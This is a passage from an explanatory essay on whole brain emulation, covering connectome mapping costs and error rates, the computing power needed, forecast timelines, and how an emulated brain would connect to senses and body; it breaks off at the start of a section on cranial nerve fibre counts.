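# Whole brain emulation: the scale of the wiring, the connection to senses and body, and what neural plasticity can repair

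## What a brain emulation is and why its connections to the outside matter

Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail, rebuild it as software, and run the software so that it behaves essentially as the original does. Nobody has done it for a human being. Later authors still take most of their definitions from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

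Most work on emulation concerns which cells inside the brain connect to each other, and how strongly. But a brain also receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and gut and sends commands to muscles, nearly all through nerve fibres. A scan that stops at the edge of the brain leaves these fibres unconnected at one end, so whoever builds the emulation has to connect each one to something. Supporters of emulation tend to regard this as a small job, partly because there are far fewer fibres than connections inside the brain, and partly because brains adapt to unusual inputs. Whether they are right depends on some basic neuroscience.

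### Neurons, fibres and maps

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals from other neurons through a tree of short branches. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long extension called the nerve fibre or axon. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system.

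A spike in a fibre from the eye does not differ in kind from one in a fibre from the ear. Whether a spike leads to sight or hearing depends on where its fibre ends. If you press gently on the side of a closed eye, you see a patch of light, because the pressure sets off cells whose signals go to the visual parts of the brain. By the same logic, if builders attached a camera to the fibres of an emulation's ear, the emulation would hear noise rather than see anything.

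Sensory nerve fibres mostly keep their order on the way into the brain. Neighbouring points on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, send signals to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and the skin has a similar arrangement. Neuroscientists call this a topographic map. The map for hearing, called tonotopy, is ordered by sound frequency. The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, responds to high notes at one end and low notes at the other, and the hearing pathway preserves that order. These maps give an engineer a rough idea of what a fibre carries before testing it. A mis-wiring puts the signal from one sensor, or the command for one muscle, on a fibre that belongs to another. The error can be as mild as a swap between two neighbouring fibres or as severe as a complete shuffle.

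Plasticity is lasting change in a nervous system's connections or responses, whether from activity, learning or injury. Synapses strengthen and weaken, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Much of this happens in critical periods, stages of early life when experience shapes the wiring far more than it does later. Better performance does not by itself show that the brain has re-sorted its inputs, because a person can also improve by making better use of existing connections or by finding a way to work around the fault. People who lose a hand or their sight often develop impressive new abilities, and *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) disputes the popular explanation that idle brain tissue has taken on a new function.

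### Emulation and simulation

A simulation copies a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory trace or report that it had none.

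Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition of emulation. Suppose the brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and produces an output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with its own rule $F$, simulates the first if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ once we match up the states of the two systems. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial differences then grow until the two systems diverge. A softer requirement is that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

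For a brain, the input $I$ is whatever arrives through the nerve fibres and the blood. A model with exactly the right $f$ would count as a perfect emulation under this definition even if it received its inputs on the wrong fibres, but it would behave nothing like the person.

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success on a scale:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given scale, with their properties and interactions |
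| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
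| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

They leave the three parts of level 6 mostly aside as too hard to define or test. The first two levels need no connection to the outside, since they describe data. From level 4 on, the criteria include appropriate behaviour, which a model cannot show without some way to sense and act.

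At the workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced a separate scale of eleven levels for how finely the model represents the brain. Level 1 has only abstract modules that process information, level 2 has brain regions and the links between them, and level 3 has the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 has individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the voltages, currents and ion channels of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Level 7 adds the amount of each protein, level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, and level 9 adds where those complexes are in the cell. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum mechanics.

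In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that emulation would need a model at levels 4 to 6 and a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll reflects only expert opinion at one meeting.

Whole brain emulation rests on a few assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. There must be some scale below which the details stop mattering, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire. The components at that scale must be understood well enough to model, though nobody has to understand how together they produce a mind. Computers must be able to run the resulting model. The last assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "brain-centeredness", is that accurate behaviour requires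 simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed this among the open questions.

### The loop of brain, body and environment

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a complete system as three programs that run in a loop. The brain emulator produces motor signals. A body simulator turns them into muscle contractions, or directly into movements of a virtual body. An environment simulator works out the effects of those movements, such as a hand tipping over a cup. The body simulator then converts these events into the nerve signals that real eyes, skin and joints would have sent, which become the brain emulator's next input. A robot can replace the virtual body, and the body software then only has to translate between neural activity and physical signals.

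Early emulations could do without most connections to the outside, but not for long. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Sensing also depends on acting, since people see by quickly moving their eyes from one object to another. Sandberg told Gizmodo that just projecting patterns onto the visual cortex would not match how we experience the world.

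The blood also connects the brain to the body, bringing it hormones, glucose, oxygen and much else. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of compounds in human metabolism at 2,000 to 2,500. Most of them change no faster than from second to second, so a model of body chemistry should be simple compared with a model of the brain. In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, Wolven (2018), a science fiction writer and self-described layman, doubts this, and his objection is reasonable. Hunger depends on blood glucose, temperature, the state of the gut and more, and all of these have to vary over time as they would in a real body in a plausible place. Wolven compares the problem to modeling a thermostat. Three rules describe the switch completely, but a realistic model also needs temperatures, and second-by-second temperatures for a house in Alaska are much harder to get than the rules. I expect this problem to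 be worst for a wholly virtual body.

 A robot's cameras and microphones pick up realistic variation for free, although a robot has no gut.

Sandberg and Bostrom set two standards for an emulation's body and environment, "adequate" and "convincing." An adequate body gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, while a convincing body feels nearly or wholly like the original. An adequate environment lets experimenters evaluate how the emulation works, while a convincing one is hard or impossible to tell from reality. Early emulations need only the adequate kind, so they conclude that the body is not a major bottleneck. They thought the game engines of 2008 might already be good enough for testing. As a demanding test of an animal's body model, they suggest connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the model fools the animal.

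Convincing surroundings might matter only for an emulated person's long-term well-being, and even then they would not have to be exact. People accept a 20% change in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, and a 3% change when they are. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation's body could probably do without a spleen. But leaving out the fluttering in the stomach that comes with nerves would change how it feels to be scared.

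Both standards describe the quality of the signals, on the assumption that they reach the right fibres. A superb virtual eye whose signals reached fibres at random would not even be adequate unless the emulation could learn the new arrangement, while a coarse eye with the right connections might be. Sandberg and Bostrom do expect some learning. They suggest that new emulations may need time and effort to get used to unfamiliar bodies, and that an emulated brain with a generic spinal cord might need months.

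### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating the outside connections as a minor problem is scattered over three decades of papers, interviews and blog posts. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Researchers can map the brain's internal wiring.
2. The interface, meaning the fibres and chemical signals that link brain and body, is small beside that wiring.
3. Engineers can connect the interface at least roughly.
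4. Plasticity repairs the errors that remain.
5. Sensory implants already show such repair at work.

A brain emulation can't be built, or connected to anything outside it, without a map of the brain's wiring. The evidence on mapping covers how much tissue researchers have scanned, what the scans cost, and how many errors remain in the tracing. The economist Robin Hanson argues that such a map, plus a model of how each type of cell processes signals, would be enough to emulate a brain. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares this to moving an old program to a new computer. An emulator makes the new computer behave like the old one so the program can run, and whoever writes the emulator need not understand how the program works.

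The interface is small if measured by counting fibres, since a bundle of a million fibres is tiny compared with the brain's synapses. But the count alone cannot show that the job is easy, because someone still has to find out what each fibre carries. Wolven reports that enthusiasts commonly point to the interface's small size and reason that anyone who can emulate the brain can manage the spinal cord too.

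Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought a very rough connection to the world could be enough. He wrote that an upload with no connection would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, but that with "even very crude fingers and eyes or ears" uploads might find life worth living, and might do productive work that needs little interaction, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. He expected better robot bodies or virtual reality to open up most other trades later. This is plausible, since many people do such work with severely limited senses or movement. But a crude eye that sends a few signals to the right places is different from a mis-wired one, which may send a great many to the wrong places. Hanson's argument lowers the standard the body must meet, but does not explain how anyone would find the right fibres to connect it to.

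Evidence about an emulation's connections to the outside comes from anatomy, from attempts to connect a simulated animal brain to a simulated body, and from implants that stimulate the brain directly. In the University of Washington's *UW model shows cortical implants like Elon Musk's Blindsight unlikely to exceed* (2024), the vision scientist Ione Fine explains that visual implants are difficult because each cell in the visual cortex has its own code, and nobody can stimulate 44,000 cells in a blind person one at a time and ask for a drawing of each result. An emulation would make the stimulation easier, because software can activate any cell at will, but somebody would still have to interpret the answers.

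Some proponents of brain emulation expect plasticity to make up for engineers' mistakes. In *Nerve transfers as a window into the capacity for human sensory adaptation*, a 2017 blog post for the Brain Preservation Foundation, Andy McKenzie calls adaptation to new inputs a "relatively small and straightforward step" compared with the other challenges of uploading. His evidence includes changes in the brain's maps after the loss of a finger or of sight, and patients who learn to use a muscle through a nerve that used to serve another. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, expects plasticity to help emulations feel comfortable in virtual or robotic bodies. Makin and Krakauer challenge the usual interpretation of amputation and blindness, so those cases cannot settle whether plasticity can correct such mistakes. Better tests come from animals whose eyes or nerves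 surgeons have rearranged, and from brain–computer interfaces. Experimenters can scramble an interface's decoder, the algorithm that turns neural activity into commands, so they know exactly what error the brain has to overcome.

Implants are the evidence cited most often. Koene (2006) presents neural prostheses, whole brain emulation and mind uploading as three steps of increasing difficulty. His precedents are cochlear implants (which about 100,000 people had at the time), retinal prostheses, and an experimental device for the hippocampus, a region important for memory. That device would record signals on one side of a damaged area, compute what healthy tissue would have done with them, and stimulate the other side. On this view, prostheses that replaced every region would together form an emulation. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen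 and Koene, 2025) still describes an emulation as a prosthesis for the original brain.

Hanson used the cochlear implant in a similar way. He wrote that 200,000 people with artificial ears prove daily that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without copying all its physics (quoted in Lee 2011, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*). Lee, a technology writer, answered that nobody made the implant by scanning an ear and copying it. Engineers already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals and built a new device to do that, whereas no one has such a specification for the brain. Lee's reply is a good argument against treating implants as evidence that a scanned brain would run. It leaves open whether they are evidence of repair through neural plasticity, which depends on how well users adapt when the device sends a sound's signal to the wrong place.

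Even strong evidence of repair in cochlear implant users would not by itself show that an emulation could make similar repairs. The implant's artificial sensor feeds a living brain that has its own plasticity, while an emulation has only the plasticity that its builders put into the model. According to Schons, any viable emulation must have activity-driven changes in wiring, as well as the wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, and certain non-neuronal cells and hormones. Schons finds no existing brain model that has all of these components.

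## Mapping and running the brain's internal wiring

Nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. The largest complete map is of a fruit fly's brain, and a person has about half a million times as many neurons. The methods behind the fly map also work on mammals. The remaining uncertainties are how much a larger map would cost, how many errors it would contain, and whether it would hold enough information to run an emulation.

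### From tissue to a running model

Every method that can resolve synapses deep inside a brain works only on dead tissue. A living brain moves too much. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats, where each heartbeat shifts the brain by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres and breathing shifts it further. Magnetic resonance imaging can image the brain through the skull, but water molecules drift during the scan and blur anything finer than about 8 micrometres, which is about 150 times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres.

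The first step is to preserve the brain. Technicians soak it in chemicals that lock its structure in place, stain the cell membranes with heavy metals, and embed it in hard plastic. This ends all electrical activity and erases anything the brain held only in that activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to have amnesia for the period just before the scan, but nothing worse, since people whose brain activity stopped in very cold water have recovered.

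A diamond knife then cuts the plastic block into slices 30 to 50 nanometres thick. In 2008, technicians still scooped most slices off a water bath by hand with an eyelash. A prototype at Harvard had begun to collect them automatically on a long tape, which researchers can store and photograph again later. Other machines photograph the top of the block and then shave it off. This avoids handling slices, but leaves only one chance to photograph each layer.

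An electron microscope photographs the slices, and software aligns the photographs and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. The software identifies synapses by their appearance: a cluster of tiny sacs of neurotransmitter on one side of a junction and a dark band on the other. It can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces (a split) or join pieces of different neurons (a merge), so human proofreaders look for both errors and correct them. Before the wiring can be run as a simulation, modellers still have to give every neuron and synapse its numerical properties, such as how strongly a spike affects the next cell.

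### A zettabyte of images

To follow fibres 50 nanometres wide, the images need a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice. If the slices are 50 nanometres thick, each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) takes up 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 cubic nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, so the number of voxels is

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{-3}\ \text{m}^3}{1.25\times10^{-24}\ \text{m}^3}\approx 1.1\times10^{21}.$$

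At one byte per voxel, that is 1.1 zettabytes, enough to fill about a billion one-terabyte drives. Schons uses 10-nanometre cubes and gets $1.4\times10^{21}$ voxels, so the exact shape of the voxel has little effect on the total.

Nobody has to store all of this at once. Software can extract the neurons from one batch of images, delete the images and move on to the next batch. The finished wiring diagram would be around a hundred thousand times smaller than the raw data. However, once the images are deleted, they can't be checked again, which is a serious drawback when the original brain no longer exists. Keeping the slices on tape would solve this, but the tape would have to be stored.

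Imaging speed is a harder problem. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams, and each beam reading a million voxels per second. Together, these would take about 35 years to image one human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom cut this to less than four years by assuming that only a tenth of the tissue needs full resolution, because cell bodies and bundles of insulated fibres are easy to follow in coarser images. They thought such microscopes could exist within ten years.

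In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a plan for mapping a mouse brain. According to Schons, 20 electron microscopes would run for five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images. At one byte per voxel, each microscope would image 160 million voxels per second, about a sixth of the speed Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped for. At that rate, 1,000 microscopes would need 280 years to image a whole human brain, or 28 years if a tenth of the tissue were enough.

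### How small errors multiply

A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, so even a very accurate process makes many mistakes. If the software gets one synapse in a thousand wrong, there will be $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ wrong synapses. This is probably tolerable, because each neuron would have only one to ten wrong synapses out of 1,000 to 10,000, and real synapses are unreliable anyway.

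Tracing errors do more damage, because one wrong turn changes every connection beyond it. Suppose technicians cut the brain into blocks one millimetre wide, and the software fails to match a fibre across a cut with probability $p$. The chance of following a fibre correctly across $n$ cuts is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A fibre 10 centimetres long crosses about 100 cuts. If the software has a one in a thousand chance of mistracing a fibre at each cut, it traces about 90% of such fibres correctly, and the rest end up in the wrong place or nowhere. If the chance is one in a hundred, it traces only 37% correctly. These error rates are hypothetical, but one early machine that cut and photographed tissue in a single pass did damage a strip up to 5 micrometres wide between neighbouring columns. Sandberg and Bostrom call this kind of loss a high priority to solve. Long fibres are the most exposed to it,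 including those that run from the brain to the body.

If a tenth of all neurons had one tracing error each, there would be $10^{10}$ errors. A proofreader who found and fixed one every minute would need about 170 million hours, or more than 80,000 working years.

Splits are probably less harmful than merges. A split removes connections, as a small injury does, and brains cope well with many small injuries. A merge creates a false connection that sends signals from one circuit into another, possibly unrelated one. Nobody knows how many of either error an emulation could tolerate, because no emulation exists to test. The number would depend on whether the emulation can rewire itself.

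### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The first complete wiring map, published in 1986, covers the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Researchers traced it by hand. Schons puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million for the worm. For small animals such as flies, the cost has since fallen to about $100 per neuron.

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. At $100 per neuron, a map of this size costs about $14 million. The FlyWire map leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. In September 2026 Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their collaborators published the newest map, which covers the complete central nervous system of a male fly, including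 the nerve cord, and contains about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

The best map of a mammal's brain wiring covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the MICrONS consortium published it in 2025. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The cube contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly brain has. But it is only about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and proofreaders have corrected only part of the map. Fibres that enter or leave the cube are also cut off at its faces, so anyone who runs it as a model has to invent the missing input. Connecting a whole brain to a body poses the same problem on a larger scale.

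Recordings and wiring from the same individual are the most useful data for building an emulation, but they are very rare. The other large example is a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tests and then scanned its brain. Getting one good fish took hundreds of attempts, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Proofreading was again the slowest part, and Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the map in 2026.

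### The price of a mouse brain

A mouse has about 70 million neurons in roughly half a cubic centimetre of brain. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging all of it would cost $200–300 million, and that proofreading, or correcting the software's mistakes, would cost another $7–21 billion, at least twenty times as much. It estimated that the project could take 17 years.

This is because mouse neurons are large and have many branches. According to Schons, a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, a year's work for 1.4 million people. The Wellcome estimate is only $100–300 per neuron, while Schons says proofreading a rodent neuron has cost about $1,000 so far. So the estimate already seems to be based on much faster proofreading.

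Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. He bases this on better microscopy, coloured labels for neurons and better tracing software.

Light microscopes cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water to make it swell. If the tissue grows twentyfold in each direction, a light microscope can resolve details that were originally 10 nanometres across. Researchers can also stain the swollen tissue with fluorescent dyes that mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. However, twentyfold growth in each direction multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a mouse brain becomes 4 litres of gel and a human brain about 11,000 litres. Technicians would have to process a human brain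 in many pieces, and they could lose track of a fibre at each cut.

Protein barcodes make tracing easier. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has developed a way to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies make visible. If a neuron can have or lack each of $n$ proteins, there are $2^n$ combinations, so 20 proteins would give about a million. Distant neurons can share a barcode, as long as neurons whose fibres run close together have different ones. Software can then rejoin pieces of a fibre across a gap because their colours match, and it can detect where two neurons have been wrongly joined because the colours suddenly change.

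Google's tracing program PATHFINDER, released in 2025, also works on ordinary grey images. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of human-checked neurons to learn how real neurons branch and curve. When the program considers joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, so that it covers 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. Around 2001, tracing membranes by hand took an hour or two per cubic micrometre.

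An eightyfold reduction would bring Wellcome's proofreading cost down to $90–260 million. The reported speed implies a similar cost. At PATHFINDER's pace, half a cubic centimetre ($5\times10^{11}$ cubic micrometres) takes 7.4 million hours, or about $220 million if those are hours of human work at $30 each. So PATHFINDER alone would not bring the whole project down to $100 million. That would also require cheaper imaging, and barcodes or better software that removed most of the remaining human work.

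Later in the same essay, Schons gives a higher figure of the low hundreds of millions for the first mouse map and tens of millions for each one after that. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists a first mouse map among projects that cost $100 million or more. The higher figure is easier to defend, but both figures are still projections in late 2026. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033.

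For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map, with tens of billions for later ones. That factor roughly matches the ratio of neuron counts, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain. Proofreading is an even bigger obstacle, since a 1.4-litre human brain would take 20 billion hours at PATHFINDER's pace. A human map is only realistic if software can trace neurons with almost no human help, which many of the experts Schons spoke to think will happen soon. For the map to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about a cent, one ten-thousandth of today's price for a fly.

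### What a map leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but gives only limited evidence of what each connection does. Synapses with a thick dark band on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, and those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Strength is harder to determine, because some synapses are "silent" (they lack a receptor they need to respond) but look the same as working ones in an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom considered estimating such properties from images the hardest and least understood part of the whole process, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe it as unsolved.

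The alternative is to record what neurons do and adjust the model until it does the same, which takes a great deal of data. Different combinations of ion channels can produce the same firing pattern in a neuron, yet each combination has to be fairly precise to work, so many candidates can remain after a few minutes of recording. Schons estimates that a full recording of a mouse brain would need 200 measurements per second from each neuron, or 14 billion per second in total. The best current method measures about a million mouse neurons 20 times per second, which is 700 times too few measurements. A human brain would need almost a million times more than this method provides.

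Critics of emulation often point out that researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still cannot emulate the animal accurately. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it can move. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes more generally that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

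This explanation is plausible, but it means the critics are right on an important point. Hanson said emulation would require a map of the brain and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. The worm shows that the models can still be missing decades after the map is complete, even for a nervous system of only 302 neurons.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model from the fly's wiring diagram, gave every neuron the same kind of simple firing rule, and fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons. Activity spread through the network and set off the neurons that control feeding, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. So for some circuits, the wiring carries much of the information. But the test covered only a few well-studied behaviours, and most of the model's neurons were silent.

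Neurons also influence each other without synapses. Some signalling chemicals spread through the fluid between cells, and electric currents in one fibre can make its neighbours slightly more excitable. A model could include these effects by dividing the brain into cubes 10 micrometres on a side and tracking the conditions in each. Sandberg and Bostrom give the number of cubes as $1.4\times10^{12}$ in one chapter and $1.4\times10^{18}$ in another. The smaller number is correct, because a brain volume of 1.4 litres divided by a cube volume of $10^{-15}$ cubic metres is $1.4\times10^{12}$. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that storing the electric fields would take only about 10 terabytes of memory. If the brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia, turn out to process information in fine detail, the storage for the whole model would grow at least tenfold.

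### Computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage and processing a human emulation would need at each level of detail. The table covers levels 4 (spiking neurons), 5 (ion channels) and 6 (small molecules), the range their workshop favoured. Processing speed is in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. Some of their printed figures do not follow from the numbers beside them, so the table also gives recomputed ones.

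| Level | Storage | FLOPS as printed | FLOPS recomputed | Year a $1 million computer would be fast enough, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 petabytes | $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | 10 petabytes | $10^{22}$ | $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | 1,000 petabytes | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2044 to 2087 |

For level 4, they assume $10^{15}$ synapses that each need 10 operations per time step, with 1,000 steps per second, for a total of $10^{19}$ operations per second. For level 5, they divide the neurons into $10^{15}$ compartments, short stretches that each have a single voltage. They state that each compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond, which gives $10^{21}$ operations per second. Their printed figure of $10^{22}$ is right only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations in every time step of a tenth of a millisecond.

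A separate estimate in the appendix also uses $10^{15}$ compartments and gives $1.2\times10^{18}$ operations per second. The correct result is $1.2\times10^{21}$, because the estimate treats 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The memory figure beside it should be $1.12\times10^{17}$ bits, not $1.12\times10^{28}$.

The recomputed level 4 figure agrees well with a modern estimate by Schons that a human brain model with the simplest possible neurons needs about $10^{19}$ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, or around 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs). El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the public ranking of November 2025, reached $1.8\times10^{18}$ FLOPS and has more than 5 petabytes of memory. It is five or six times too slow for level 4, between 500 and 5,000 times too slow for level 5, and more than five million times too slow for level 6. The ranking measures speed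 in high-precision arithmetic. Neurons are noisy, so a model could probably use lower precision and run faster, but this would not close the gap at level 6.

Computers have also improved more slowly than the optimistic dates assumed. The leading machine of 2008 reached $1.7\times10^{15}$ FLOPS, so the record grew about a thousandfold in 17 years, or tenfold every six years. Sandberg and Bostrom based their early dates on supercomputers improving tenfold in less than four years. On that trend, a billion-dollar project could have had enough computing power for level 5 by 2022. Their later dates, based on ordinary computers improving tenfold every 6.4 years, look much more realistic.

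Researchers have already simulated networks as large as a human brain, though without a human brain's wiring. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran one with $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{15}$ synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The network fit into memory because his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. An emulation cannot use this method, because its connections must match those of a particular brain.

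In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Schons reports that the simulation ran 120 times slower than real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity. Each neuron had 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members. The processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from each other. Schons thinks moving data is a tighter limit than arithmetic, and Zanichelli and colleagues agree.

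More detailed simulations are much smaller. In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They divided each neuron into many compartments, as level 5 requires, and the model ran roughly thirty times slower than a real cortex. Its wiring came from statistics about mouse brains in general, since nobody has a map of any one mouse's cortex, and this missing data is a bigger obstacle to emulating a mouse than computing power is.

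### When it might happen

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. Their dates covered only computing power. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other requirements. He drew random values for the level of detail, the budget (from a million to a billion dollars), the future growth of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would need. Emulation arrives in each scenario when the slowest of these is ready:

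$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

Across 100,000 scenarios, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and the chance of success before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of data on past computers, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in 32%. The model assumes that emulation is possible, and Sandberg admits that its inputs are largely his own guesses. It is most useful for showing how much depends on which requirement comes last. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be so powerful that the first emulation is soon followed by a great many copies, or by very fast ones.

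The latest forecasts are similar. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also forecast three to eight years for the small animals, and "a few decades" for humans. The two forecasts are hardly independent, since one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the report that Schons led.

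The budget for emulating a human brain, tens of billions of dollars, looks too low. Schons calculates that the map alone would cost $100 billion at current prices, so he must be counting on steep price falls. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people. They would be generic human brains without any one person's memories, so uploading a particular person would take longer.

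Some people have hoped that emulation might arrive before superintelligent AI, because a mind copied from a human could be easier to trust than one built from scratch. Schons took up the subject partly for this reason, but now has doubts because AI is advancing so fast. His own dates support those doubts, since they imply that superintelligent AI will come first if it arrives before the late 2040s.

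AI could bring those dates forward, since tracing and proofreading are software problems. But it can do little to shorten the time tissue takes to fix, swell and stain, and any careful team would test the whole process on animals before destroying a human brain. Schons doubts that faster software will speed up the entire process, which has dozens of interdependent steps. A superintelligent AI with thousands of microscopes might still finish within a few years, but emulation would then have come after superintelligent AI. Emulation seems likely to come first only if AI development slows greatly or emulation receives far more money than it does now.

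## Counting the nerve fibres that enter and leave the brain

Roughly six million nerve fibres connect a human brain to the rest of the body, about one for every 15,000 neurons inside it. This total combines many separate estimates, some good and others little better than guesses, and it changes a lot depending on where the brain is taken to end.

Twelve pairs of cranial nerves attach directly to the brain. They mostly serve the head, but the vagus runs down to the heart, lungs and gut. Nearly all other nerve signals pass through the spinal cord.

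### The cranial nerves

To count the fibres in a nerve, anatomists stain a thin cross-section and look at it under a microscope. They usually count the fibres in a few small patches and scale the total up to the area of the whole nerve.

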